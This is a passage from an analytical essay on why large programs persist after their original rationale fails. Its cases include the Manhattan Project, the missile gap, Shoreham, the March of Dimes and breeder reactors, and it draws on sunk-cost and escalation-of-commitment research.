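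Many of them may not have known. In June 1945 a group of Chicago scientists wrote the Franck Report, which argued against a surprise attack on Japan. In a passage that the Grimm Gallery reprints, they recalled that they had constantly feared what the Germans might achieve "to the last day of the European war". They had a motive for stressing Germany, because their argument was stronger if the bomb had been a defence against Hitler. But Glenn Seaborg, who led the team that first isolated plutonium, similarly remembered that in 1944 he and his colleagues certainly thought Germany would be the target. Byers (2002), however, writes in *CERN Courier* that fear of German atomic bombs was already fading in 1944 and that many scientists had begun to worry about a postwar arms race instead. The third date therefore ranges over at least five months, from December 1944 for Rotblat to May 1945 for the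 Chicago group.

Ignorance only partly explains why people stayed on the project, though. Everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and Makhijani (2025) points out that nobody resigned then either.

The 1943 discussion of Truk took far longer to reach the people it concerned. In February 1995 Makhijani showed the minutes to Hans Bethe, who had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. "I am amazed," said Bethe, who had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Seaborg had thought so too, and David Hawkins, the laboratory's historian, said that the scientists had had no idea. Yet Hewlett and Anderson had mentioned the meeting in their official history in 1962, 33 years earlier. A publication date is therefore only the earliest date the public could have known a fact, and the people who would care most about it may not learn of it until decades later.

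Some officials had a further reason to want a working bomb. In 1944 members of Congress were demanding to know what the secret project was doing with so much money and labour. Jack Madigan, a War Department official, predicted that nobody would investigate the project if it succeeded, but that if it failed, "they won't investigate anything else". In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned Roosevelt that a failed project would face "relentless investigation and criticism". Makhijani thinks this pressure helped make the project unstoppable, but officials might have continued without it, because the war with Japan would still have given them a motive to finish the bomb.

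Makhijani writes that Groves sped up the program after the Strasbourg papers came to light, before large-scale separation of plutonium had begun. By then the program had spent most of its money, and its workforce had peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. Popp and colleagues conclude that by 1944 the cost and complexity were so high that "there could be no question but to continue". This is probably how officials felt, but it is the sunk cost mistake if used as a justification. The better argument for finishing was that the remaining cost was small compared with what a working bomb might achieve against Japan, though this argument would have had to include the dangers that the bomb created after the war.

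### The missile gap

Twelve years after the war, American officials again came to believe that a hostile dictatorship was ahead. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October. In November the expert panel that wrote the Gaither Report warned the president of a coming "missile gap". Belfield (2022) tells the story in *Are you really in a race?*, drawing largely on the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force.

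In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the 1960s. A force of several hundred that early could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back. Ellsberg worked seventy-hour weeks on the problem, and he and a colleague did not join RAND's generous pension plan because they doubted they would live to collect it.

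The premise was false almost from the start. According to Belfield, the Soviets decided in 1958 not to build up an ICBM force. Khrushchev was bluffing when he boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. By Ellsberg's account, a new American estimate in 1961 put the number of Soviet ICBMs at four, all at one site, while the United States had about forty.

Belfield dates the estimate to June 1961, but the intelligence agencies made their sharp downward revision that September. The declassified text put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. Ellsberg's figure of four may be a count of missiles that analysts had seen. By either figure, the United States was ahead, and the Soviets had nothing close to a force that could disarm it in a first strike.

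The estimate obviously undermined the assumed number of Soviet missiles, but Ellsberg saw that it also undermined the premise that the Soviets were bent on world conquest, as Hitler had been. In the three years after their first test, the only period when a surprise attack might have worked, they could have built many more missiles and chose not to. A program's defenders can fairly easily replace a wrong number by postponing the forecast a few years, but they have a much harder time explaining why an enemy intent on attack passed up its best chance.

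Few people could draw this conclusion, because the government classified the estimate above Top Secret and most of the analysts who had worked on the missile gap could not see the estimate. The Army and Navy had doubted the gap in the 1950s, but the government had sidelined their dissent. The public learned that the United States was well ahead on 21 October 1961, when the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made this clear in a speech. The public therefore found out only weeks after the leaders did, a far shorter delay than for the German bomb.

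### Why the United States kept building missiles

The American force grew from about forty ICBMs in 1961 to 1,054 by 1967. Several explanations compete.

Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, gave his own explanation for the size of the American arsenal in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. He said that the Soviets had very few missiles in 1961 but had the factories to build many more, and that the United States had to insure itself against that. He admitted that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans. On his account, the premise changed from "they have the missiles" to "they could have them soon". The worry had some basis, since the Soviets did start a large build-up around 1966. But the new premise is very hard to refute, because any industrial country could build more missiles.

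A second explanation is that planners had too few missiles for their target list, which Foster gave as the origin of MIRV. If he was right, they wanted missiles for reasons that had little to do with how many the Soviets had.

The third is domestic politics. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Belfield notes that nobody knows how much Kennedy believed in it. The Air Force wanted more Minutemen than it got, and McNamara had to settle on a number he could defend against the Air Force's supporters.

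The American force stayed at 1,054 missiles even after the Soviets had more launchers. If the Americans had been matching the Soviet force, their number should have kept rising as the Soviets caught up. This is partial evidence that the number came out of bargaining rather than simple matching. It is only partial because from 1970 the United States was putting several warheads on each missile (MIRV), which reduced the need for more missiles. Insurance explains why officials wanted a large force in 1961 better than it explains why they stopped at that size.

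The table puts the two programs side by side.

| | Manhattan Project | Missile gap |
|---|---|---|
| Premise false | June 1942, when Speer gives up on a bomb (Popp and colleagues) | 1958, when the Soviets decide against a build-up (Belfield) |
| Leaders know | December 1944 (Houghton) | September 1961 |
| Staff know | December 1944 for Rotblat, May 1945 or later for many others | 1961 for Ellsberg, later for colleagues without access |
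| Public knows | 1947, when Goudsmit publishes his book on Alsos | 21 October 1961, Gilpatric's speech |
| Program changes because of it | No slowdown | No slowdown, and about 1,000 more ICBMs by 1967 |

Leaders took about two and a half years to learn the truth about Germany's bomb program and about three to learn it about Soviet missiles. The public found out more than two years after the leaders in the German case and about a month after them in the Soviet case. Both American programs continued anyway. Secrecy may have stopped individual scientists from leaving the bomb project, but the missile build-up went on after the public knew, so telling the public does not by itself stop a program.

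### Were these mistaken races?

Belfield argues that in both cases well-meaning experts worked hard to win a race that their opponent was not in. He estimates that the scientists brought the atomic bomb forward by perhaps a decade and that the missile experts brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years. Both figures are guesses about what would have happened otherwise. He wrote the essay to warn people who might one day feel pushed into an AI race, and his main advice is to make sure the race is real before joining it.

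One reader objected that this was hindsight, since in 1939 nobody could rule out a Nazi bomb and the consequences of being wrong would have been enormous. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start. He was more troubled that accurate information did not stop the build-up when it arrived in 1944 and 1961. Another reader suggested that the tragedy was continuing afterwards, not Einstein's letter. The five dates make this easier to discuss, since starting because of a reasonable fear and continuing after the leaders know better are separate decisions, often made by different people.

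A more serious objection is that two cases cannot show a general pattern. Belfield picked two races that turned out to be mistaken, and a reader pointed out that his essay mentions errors in the other direction without letting them affect its conclusions. He could also have added cases that support his argument. He describes a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when the United States built more than 2,500 bombers to counter a feared Soviet fleet of hundreds, although the Soviets only ever made 93 of the model in question. He also suggests that a similar misjudgment of American intentions fed the Soviet biological weapons program. But a longer list chosen in the same way would have the same flaw. Belfield conceded the point and replied that he meant to offer a cautionary tale and had never claimed that most races are mistaken.

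The best counterexample involves some of the same people. The Americans had assessed the German program well, but after the war they let the organization responsible fall apart. Houghton describes how its successors assumed they had years to watch the Soviet Union. They thought a Soviet atomic bomb was unlikely before 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949.

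## Finding what keeps the program going

The American missile build-up continued after the public knew that the missile gap was false, so ignorance can't have kept it going. The people who run a program, the organization around them, or outsiders who benefit from it may keep it going. Even among Rotblat's colleagues, the motives they gave him ranged from curiosity to fear for their careers. Outsiders can't observe motives directly, but these causes leave different kinds of evidence and imply different endings. A director's retirement should make a difference if her stubbornness is the cause, but her successor will probably carry on if a contract makes closing the program more expensive than continuing it.

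### The people who made the choice

Most research on escalation of commitment starts from an experiment in Staw (1976), *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, which asked 240 business students to imagine managing the finances of a company with falling profits. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would receive $10 million for research and development. The other half read that someone else had already chosen. All of them then saw figures for the next five years, in which the chosen division had either recovered or done worse, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students whose own choice had failed gave the failing division about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the previously chosen division between about $8 million and $9.5 million on average. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that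 people responsible for a failure invest more in it to prove they were right.

Other researchers have had trouble repeating this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the scenario in Polish with 365 people. Participants gave more money to divisions that were doing well, regardless of who had chosen them. Staw's theory predicts that people whose own choice had failed would give it extra money, but the study found no such effect (F = 0.15, p = 0.70). The sample was about 1.5 times the size of Staw's, so an effect as big as his should have shown up. But the researchers left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, and people who have just defended a decision may find it harder to drop.

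The rest of the record is mixed too. Among the earlier attempts that Białek and colleagues list, one found escalation in simulated management decisions, one found none in marketing decisions, and one found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. A 2022 study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt had mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), for which the researchers filed their plan in advance, found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility probably makes some people persist, but the evidence is too uneven to assume that it has this effect on any particular manager.

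Even where the effect appears, it may have little to do with saving face. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey point out in *Preference-based escalation* that people who chose an option usually like it, while a group that inherits it includes some who would have chosen differently. The choosers may invest more because more of them still believe in the option. If so, an outsider learns little from a change of director when the board picked the new director for her faith in the program. It is more useful to watch what a successor does if she had doubts before taking the job.

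### Money already spent

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested whether past spending alone makes people more willing to continue a project. They asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last tenth of the budget to finish. Other students read that the company had spent nothing so far, and only 10 of those 60 would have put $1 million into the same uncompetitive plane.

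The usual explanation comes from prospect theory, a theory of how people judge gains and losses, in which each further loss hurts less than the one before. If pain grew with the square root of the total loss, losing a first million would cause one unit of pain, but going from ten million lost to eleven would add only about 0.15. Someone who has already lost a lot will therefore take a gamble with poor odds that someone just starting would refuse. Arkes and Blumer add that stopping means admitting waste. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three later studies by Arkes on the aversion to admitting waste, and two of them replicated.

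Some of the 1985 evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. In one question, students imagined they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another on the same weekend, and expected to enjoy the cheaper trip more. Of 61 students, 33 chose the expensive trip. But when other students imagined winning a free trip, nearly the same share, 44 of 86, chose the one worth $100, though they had spent nothing. Perhaps they took a high price as a sign of a better trip.

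In a test with real money, a university theater gave randomly chosen season-ticket buyers a discount. Those who paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets in the first half of the season, compared with about 3.3 for those with discounts. There was no significant difference in the second half. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) let people who had worked to earn a lottery swap it for a plainly better one, and 23 percent kept the worse one. People's attachment to things they own explained only about a third of this.

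Roth, Robbert and Straus pooled about 100 results from 1976 to 2013 in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (2014). For decisions about whether to continue a project, the average effect was 0.44 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.62). This means the average person with money already in a project was more willing to continue than roughly two-thirds of people with no money in it. The results varied far more than chance would explain, and most came from hypothetical scenarios. Training in economics didn't reliably reduce the effect. In project decisions the effect was larger after a long delay, which is a bad sign for programs that run for decades.

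Sunk cost is only one possible reason a program keeps going. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) used meta-analysis to compare the causes researchers had proposed over 35 years, because few people had tried to weigh the theories against one another. These causes include features of the project and the organization as well as the decision-maker's psychology.

Sunk-cost thinking leaves public signs. The plainest is an argument from past spending, such as "we can't waste what we have already put in." Overly optimistic forecasts can be another. In the radar-plane scenario, students who had already invested put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100, compared with 34 for students who had not invested. An outsider can compare the program's forecasts with those of equally expert people who have nothing invested in it. A gap doesn't prove bias, since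 insiders may know more, but that explanation fails if the insiders' forecasts keep missing in the same direction.

Some researchers have proposed holding managers accountable for how they make decisions rather than for how the project turns out, so that they feel less need to prove an old decision right. *Deescalation strategies*, a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Staw, gave this idea early support, but Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the study closely in 2021 and failed to reproduce the result. Such a rule therefore gives an outsider little reason to trust a program.

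### When it makes sense to carry on

The economists McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), however, make a good case in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is rational in many situations to let past spending affect a decision. Past spending can be informative, because a team that has worked for ten years may be close to finishing. It can affect reputation, because a government that keeps abandoning projects will have trouble finding partners. And an organization that has used up its money and time on one project may be unable to start a better one. A manager who cites the past may be making one of these arguments in brief.

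Forgetting can also keep a program going. Baliga and Ely suggest in *Mnemonomics* that people who have forgotten why they started a project can treat the size of the investment as a clue that the reasons were good. In their experiment, participants with no limit on memory were less eager to finish projects that had already cost a lot. This bias reversed when the experimenters restricted what participants could remember.

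In old programs, staff retire, files go missing, and the people who remain assume that nobody would have built such an expensive laboratory without a good reason. That guess is sensible when they have no better evidence, but a written list of the program's original premises makes it unnecessary.

The reasons for a program can also improve while it is running. *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, by Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, presents a computer model that produces what looks like escalation without any decision errors. A later paper, *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991), uses Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, to show how a project's benefits can change and new ones appear while it is under way. A replacement rationale may therefore describe something people learned by doing the work.

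These arguments are strongest when a program is struggling technically but its purpose still stands. Ten years of work on the invented institute's vaccine are evidence of how close the vaccine is, but not of whether anyone still catches the fever. The reputation argument has a different weakness, because what is rational for a manager may be bad for other people. A director who keeps the laboratory open to protect her name is acting rationally, but the families next door bear part of the risk.

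The experiments are also little help in estimating how often real organizations persist irrationally. The essayist Gwern concludes in *Sunk cost* that the most convincing real cases mostly involve organizations and that their causes are probably not psychological. Keil and colleagues (2000) estimated that between 30 and 40 percent of information-systems projects show some escalation. Measures drawn from four theories, including self-justification and conflicts of interest between managers and owners, all helped distinguish those projects from the others. Much of the escalation may therefore have causes that changing one person's thinking would not remove.

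### Shoreham

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, shows that what keeps a project going can change over time. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, chose to study it because nearly all the research on escalation had concerned individuals rather than organizations. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) announced the plant in 1966 at an estimated cost of $75 million. Over the next 23 years the cost rose to more than $5 billion, and LILCO abandoned the plant without ever running it commercially.

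Ross and Staw used the case to examine a model in which different causes dominate at different times. People begin a project because its prospects look good. When the results disappoint, the people in charge want to justify their decision and protect their reputations. Later, the organization's finances and routines come to depend on the project, and outside politics may help keep it going.

In the first phase, from 1966 to about 1973, the project's own prospects were enough to keep it going. LILCO, like many American utilities, expected demand for electricity to keep growing and nuclear power to be cheap. It ordered the reactor in 1967 and soon enlarged the design from 540 to 820 megawatts. Accounts differ on the first price. *Shoreham nuclear plant construction completed*, from the Long Island Power Authority (LIPA), the state body that later took over the plant, gives $65 million. Rumsey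 (2011), a local reporter, gives $250 million, which is probably an estimate for the larger design.

The second phase covers the rest of the 1970s. The oil crisis of 1973 weakened one premise by slowing the growth in demand, but it strengthened another. LILCO burned oil to make most of its electricity, so a nuclear plant now offered a way to avoid expensive imports. According to News 12's *Power of the People*, LILCO announced in 1977 that the plant would not be ready until 1980, and the estimated cost had passed $1 billion. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* blames the project's problems on changing federal rules and, above all, organized opposition.

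According to the model, psychological and social causes should take over at this point, since managers who had promised cheap power would have had to admit that they were wrong. Those causes are also hardest to prove here. Suppose the finished plant would be worth $2 billion and LILCO believed it needed another $500 million to finish. Finishing would then be the right choice, however much the company had already spent. If LILCO spent that money and found that it needed $500 million more, finishing would still be the right choice. By repeatedly underestimating the remaining cost, a company can spend $5 billion this way without ever committing the sunk cost mistake.

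An outsider can check for this by comparing successive estimates of the remaining cost. If they don't fall as the program spends money, the next estimate deserves little trust, whatever the managers' motives.

The third phase began with the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Federal regulators tightened their rules on emergency planning, and in 1983 Suffolk County declared that nobody could safely evacuate the area around Shoreham. By this time, LILCO's survival depended on the plant. It kept asking for higher electricity prices to pay for construction, and Rumsey notes that the state's Public Service Commission kept approving them. One energy expert told him that Shoreham was "a big giant sink that was sucking cash" and that LILCO was basically bankrupt. If the company abandoned the plant, it might never recover the money from its customers.

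LILCO replaced its chairman in early 1984, and the new one, William Catacosinos, still tried to open the plant. He had already sat on the board for several years, which weakens the evidence, but his decision still counts against the idea that one man's pride was by then the main reason the project continued. An outsider could have learned more from the company's rate requests and balance sheet than from its speeches, by asking what share of LILCO's assets was tied up in a plant that produced nothing and whether the company could survive losing it.

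The regulator's support then weakened. In June 1985, the commission ruled that LILCO had mismanaged construction and barred it from recovering $1.35 billion from customers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry*. A later court opinion by Judge Yesawich gives the commission's figure for imprudent spending as $1.395 billion. The Long Island Press lists Hurricane Gloria in 1985 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986 as further setbacks.

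None of this was enough to make LILCO stop. In 1986 the legislature set up LIPA, which, according to the Office of the New York State Comptroller, had the power to acquire LILCO's assets and close Shoreham. In February 1989 LILCO agreed to hand the plant to the state for one dollar, and in return the state allowed price increases that would keep the company solvent. About two months later, federal regulators granted Shoreham a full operating licence. LILCO gave up the finished plant because the state had removed the financial penalty for stopping. LILCO later reported paying $965 million in closure, decommissioning and property costs.

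Supporters of nuclear power can fairly apply the sunk cost argument to the decision to close the plant. By 1989 the $5 billion was gone whether or not the plant ran, so the amount wasted was no reason to close it. The right way to decide was to compare the plant's future output with its future costs and the risk to people who might be unable to evacuate. Even if LILCO was wrong to keep building in 1980, the state might also have been wrong to close the plant in 1989.

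Shoreham's stated purpose also changed less than the reasons the project continued. The plant was always supposed to make electricity, and the argument for replacing oil was reasonable. The more important change was that LILCO could no longer afford to stop, and an outsider looking only for a new mission would have missed it.

### The March of Dimes

The polio charity that Sills studied, now called the March of Dimes, lost much of its original purpose because it succeeded. President Roosevelt founded it in 1938, and it paid for patients' care and for research, including Jonas Salk's work on the vaccine that came into use in 1955. Polio cases in the United States fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957. The charity still had patients to look after, but it no longer needed a national campaign on the old scale.

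Before the charity announced its new mission, Sills argued in *The Volunteers* that it would probably find another goal. Local volunteers had built a national fundraising network, and many valued the work for reasons beyond polio, such as serving their towns. Some already thought the charity could take on other diseases. The new mission was birth defects and arthritis, and the charity later concentrated on the health of babies.

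Most people approve of this change, and for good reasons. The charity had achieved its original goal, and it announced the new one openly. Research on birth defects would have justified founding a charity in 1958 if this one had not existed. The new work also used the organization's skill at raising small donations and choosing scientists to fund.

Sills compared it with organizations that coped less well. One was the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression. As Social Security took over its cause, its leaders turned to social events and vitamin sales to keep the organization going. That looks like goal displacement, since the money no longer served a purpose close to the original.

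Spending records are the best way to tell a real succession from a nominal one. In a real succession, the organization moves money and staff to the new goal within a few years. A charity that announces a campaign against birth defects but keeps spending its budget on its old offices has mainly changed its stated goal. The polio charity changed its work when it changed its reason, but the fever institute continued its risky work, giving new reasons for growing the same virus.

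### Solutions looking for problems

Sills explains why an organization wants another goal, but not where the particular goal comes from. Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen offered an answer in 1972 with their "garbage can" model of decision-making. The model was meant for organizations such as universities, where goals are vague, nobody fully understands what works, and people drift in and out of meetings.

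The model separates four things that ordinary accounts of decisions join together: problems, solutions, participants and choice opportunities. Problems are things people worry about. Solutions, such as an existing laboratory or a favourite technology, have supporters who want a use for them. Participants have limited time and attention. Choice opportunities are occasions when the organization has to decide something, such as a budget meeting or a contract renewal. Each choice opportunity is a can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. Which problem gets attached to which solution depends a good deal on what was in the can at the time.

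Cohen and his co-authors simulated this on a computer with ten decision-makers, ten choices and twenty problems, varying the rules across 324 runs. In many runs, the decision-makers made a choice before any problem became attached to it, or after the problems attached to it had moved elsewhere. Starbuck summarises the result as a claim that decisions rarely match an action with a problem it solves.

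The model predicts that a program's replacement reason will come from whatever worries its funders when it needs approval. If the fever institute's funding is due for renewal in a year when ministers are anxious about bioterrorism, the director will say that the institute protects the country from bioterrorism. Directors of other programs will make the same claim at about the same time, and the staff's daily work will hardly change. If the reason came from real analysis, there should be a study, preferably written before the deadline, that considered other ways of meeting the need, and the program should have changed its design to fit the new reason.

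An outsider can test this by comparing the date the new reason first appeared with the dates of budgets, changes of minister and big news stories. They can also check when the program acquired the equipment it now says the new problem requires. If the equipment is older than the problem, the solution came first. That is common and sometimes innocent, since a laboratory can turn out to be useful for something its founders never imagined.

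Starbuck thinks the garbage can model makes people sound too random. He argues that organizations act first and find the problem afterwards. If so, the new reason should fit the program suspiciously well, whereas under a pure garbage can model it may fit poorly. Bendor, Moe and Shotts objected in 2001 that the computer simulation doesn't really contain solutions that look for problems, so its results can't support the part of the theory that matters most here. The prediction about replacement reasons therefore rests on the written argument and on case studies. It also covers only how a reason arrived, so a reason that a director grabbed because of a headline may still be true.

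### Supporters outside the organization

People who will never work in a program sometimes defend it. In November 1981 the U.S. Senate debated whether to keep funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal that would link the Tennessee River to the Gulf of Mexico through Mississippi and Alabama. The government had already spent $1.1 billion on it. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Denton of Alabama, who called stopping at that point "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars", and Senator Sasser of Tennessee, who said much the same. Congress kept funding the project, and the waterway opened in 1985.

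Both senators came from states that expected to benefit, but they did not mention this in their argument about waste. Arkes and Blumer accept that the senators may have had other motives, but think they chose the sunk-cost argument because they expected it to persuade people. Schlesinger's testimony on MIRV was poor evidence of motive for the same reason. To find the local interest, an outsider can map where the money goes and compare that with the votes, especially those of members on the committees that control the budget. The best evidence is a legislator who opposes similar spending elsewhere but supports the project at home.

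Contractors can go further and create sunk costs deliberately. Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who thought the trick was to start building plants before opponents noticed, so that by the time they challenged the licence, the industry would have "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground" and nobody sensible would stop it. This tactic shows up in the schedule. If a program plans its largest irreversible spending just before a review that could end it, the review may come too late to matter. The timing may have an ordinary engineering reason, so it helps to ask what a six-month delay would cost.

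Rivalry can also keep a program going, because each side fears that the other will take over its work. In the 1950s the U.S. Army and Air Force developed separate missiles, Jupiter and Thor, with a range of about 1,500 miles. In November 1956 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, ruled that only the Air Force would operate land-based missiles of that range. The Army no longer had a use for Jupiter, but its engineers in Alabama kept developing it. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the U.S. government wanted missiles as quickly as possible and ordered both types into production. The Air Force, which had preferred Thor, ended up responsible for the Jupiters that the United States placed in Italy and Turkey.

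## Testing the replacement reason: breeder reactors and the Space Shuttle

Since the timing of a new reason can't settle whether it is true, an outsider has to test it against the work that remains. Four questions cover most of the ground:

1. Does the new reason justify the cost and risk still to come?
2. Is this program the best way to serve it?
3. Did anyone put it forward before the old reason failed, or only afterwards?
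4. Could anything show that it is wrong?

Breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, and the American Space Shuttle each lost an important early reason. The replacement reasons do well on some of these questions and badly on others.

### Finishing and starting afresh

Suppose a program has spent $8 billion, needs another $2 billion to finish, and will then produce a benefit worth $3 billion. It should be finished, because the benefit exceeds the remaining cost. But it would not be worth starting today, because the same benefit would cost the full $10 billion. So a manager who says "we would never begin this today, but we should finish it" may be correct. A reason strong enough to justify starting a program today also justifies continuing it, but a weaker reason can be enough to justify finishing a program that is nearly done.

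If finishing also has a 2 percent chance of causing an accident with damage worth 100, the average loss from accidents is 2. Finishing then costs 4 in all and brings in 3, so stopping is the better choice. Finishing becomes better if the chance of an accident is below 1 percent, but few engineers could reliably tell 1 percent from 2 for a rare kind of accident.

The decision also depends on who would bear the damage. If the operator would bear only a tenth of it, its own average loss is 0.2 and its total cost is 2.2, so it will want to finish. A correct calculation of the operator's costs can therefore lead to the wrong decision for the people living nearby.

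These sums leave out the 8 already spent, though it may help indicate how much work remains. As at Shoreham, the estimate of what remains can stay at 2 for years.

### Alternatives and late reasons

A program can pass this test and still be a poor choice. If another program would deliver the same benefit of 3 at a cost of 1, its net gain would be 2. Finishing the old program would gain only 1, even if it carried no risk of an accident. Program staff rarely look for such alternatives, so outsiders usually have to propose them.

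The date of a reason matters because people who need one tend to try several. Suppose that reviewers approve an unsound reason only 10 percent of the time, and a director who has lost her original reason brings them ten unsound ones. If the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. Parliament then hears only about the reason that passed, and believes that it survived a strict review.

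To hold the overall chance to 10 percent, the reviewers would have to approve only about one unsound reason in a hundred. Real reviews are not fully independent, because a reviewer who spots the flaw in one weak argument will probably spot it in a similar one, so the true figure should be between 10 and 65 percent. A late reason may still be sound, but it needs a stricter review. It also helps to ask the program's managers which reasons they tried and dropped. If someone argued for the reason while the old one still held, this kind of search can't have produced it.

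The last question is whether the reason could fail. "Preserving our expertise" never could. A usable reason comes with a quantity and a date.

### How a breeder reactor works

Natural uranium is 99.3 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the part that ordinary reactors mainly burn. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 atom, it releases heat and more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Some of these neutrons instead hit uranium-238 and turn it into plutonium-239, which is also a fuel. An ordinary reactor makes about 0.6 atoms of new fuel for every atom that splits, according to *Fast Neutron Reactors*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body.

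A breeder has to make more than one plutonium atom for each atom of fuel it uses up. Ordinary reactors use water to slow the neutrons down, but a breeder keeps them fast, because plutonium releases more neutrons when a fast one splits it. One of those neutrons keeps the chain reaction going, and the others are available to make plutonium. The core needs concentrated fuel that is over 20 percent plutonium or a similar material. Engineers surround the core with a "blanket" of uranium-238 to catch the neutrons that leak out. They cool the reactor with liquid sodium because water would slow the neutrons. A separate plant then dissolves the used fuel and extracts the plutonium, a step called reprocessing.

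Breeder reactors can make more fuel than they use. France's Phénix made about 16 percent more. *Status of Fast Reactor Research and Technology Development*, from the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, estimates that breeding and reprocessing can extract about 60 times as much energy from the same uranium.

### What became of the four assumptions

*Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) identifies four assumptions behind the national programs: that uranium was scarce, that breeders would soon compete with ordinary reactors on cost, that they could be as safe and reliable, and that governments could manage the risk of plutonium ending up in weapons. The book's overview concludes that all four proved wrong, though the chapter on Russia does not share the overview's pessimism about the future of breeders.

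The prediction of a uranium shortage rested on a forecast of demand. In 1974 the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission expected the country to have about 2,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2008, enough to supply four times the electricity Americans actually used that year. Actual nuclear capacity in 2008 was about 100 gigawatts. The commission believed that American uranium could not support 1,000 gigawatts of ordinary reactors. Even if it was right about the uranium, there was no shortage, because far fewer reactors were built than it had forecast.

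Prospectors also found more uranium. Its price stayed below $50 a kilogram in 2006 dollars, except during peaks in the late 1970s and after 2005. Even at $130 a kilogram, uranium adds only 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, about 5 percent of the cost of electricity from a new reactor. According to one calculation that Cochran and colleagues cite, uranium would have to reach $340 a kilogram for breeders to be economical, even if they cost just 5 percent more to build than ordinary reactors. Uranium has become more expensive since then, but its peak in early 2024 was roughly $275 a kilogram, and $340 in 2000s dollars would be well over $500 today.

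Breeders have missed that 5 percent by a wide margin. Demonstration plants typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as water-cooled reactors. Western governments reported spending about $50 billion on fission and breeder research from 1974 to 2007, a total that includes work on other reactors but leaves out Russia, India and most of France's spending. In *It's time to give up on breeder reactors*, Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues (2010) put worldwide spending on breeders alone at about $100 billion. Neither figure is exact, but the spending did not produce a breeder that could compete.

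Breeder reactors also have a poor record on reliability. Ordinary reactors produce about 80 percent of what they could if they ran constantly at full power. Superphénix, a French plant and the only breeder of full commercial size, produced less than 7 percent. The World Nuclear Association attributes its 1998 closure to politics, while the IAEA blames poor economics and cheap uranium.

Safety is harder to judge. Sodium stays liquid at low pressure, so a broken pipe need not uncover the fuel, as it can in a water-cooled reactor. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and Russia's BN-600 had 27 sodium leaks and 14 fires between 1980 and 1997. Losing the sodium can also speed up the chain reaction, whereas losing the water in an ordinary reactor stops it. Specialists still disagree about whether a collapsing core could burst the containment building.

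India disproved the assumption about weapons in 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device made with the first plutonium it had separated for its breeder program. France later used its Phénix breeder reactor to make weapon-grade plutonium. By 2010, reprocessing had left the world with about 250 tons of separated plutonium and few breeders that could use it.

Supporters of breeder reactors give dates that make it fairly easy to tell when the original reason for building them stopped applying. The World Nuclear Association accepts that by the 1970s exploration had shown uranium would not be scarce for some time, and that by the 1980s breeders clearly could not compete.

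### Waste reduction as the new reason

Used nuclear fuel contains fragments of split atoms, most of which decay within a few centuries. It also contains plutonium, americium and other elements heavier than uranium, some of which stay dangerous for far longer. Supporters of fast reactors now propose using the reactors to split these heavy elements.

The physics behind the proposal is good. In an ordinary reactor, which uses slow neutrons, an atom of plutonium-240 that absorbs a neutron usually becomes a heavier atom instead of splitting. The World Nuclear Association puts the chance of splitting at 1 percent with slow neutrons and 55 percent with fast ones. For americium-241, the figures are 1 and 21 percent. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026) estimates that fast reactors could cut the volume of the most radioactive waste to about a seventh, and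 shorten the time it takes to become no more hazardous than natural uranium from about 100,000 years to 300.

The white paper labels both numbers theoretical because they assume that engineers will find ways to recover and burn the heavy elements. It also shows that much of the gain doesn't need a fast reactor, because reprocessing the fuel of ordinary reactors would cut the volume to a quarter and the time to about 8,000 years. The commission puts the cost of reprocessing, including the recycled fuel, at about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity.

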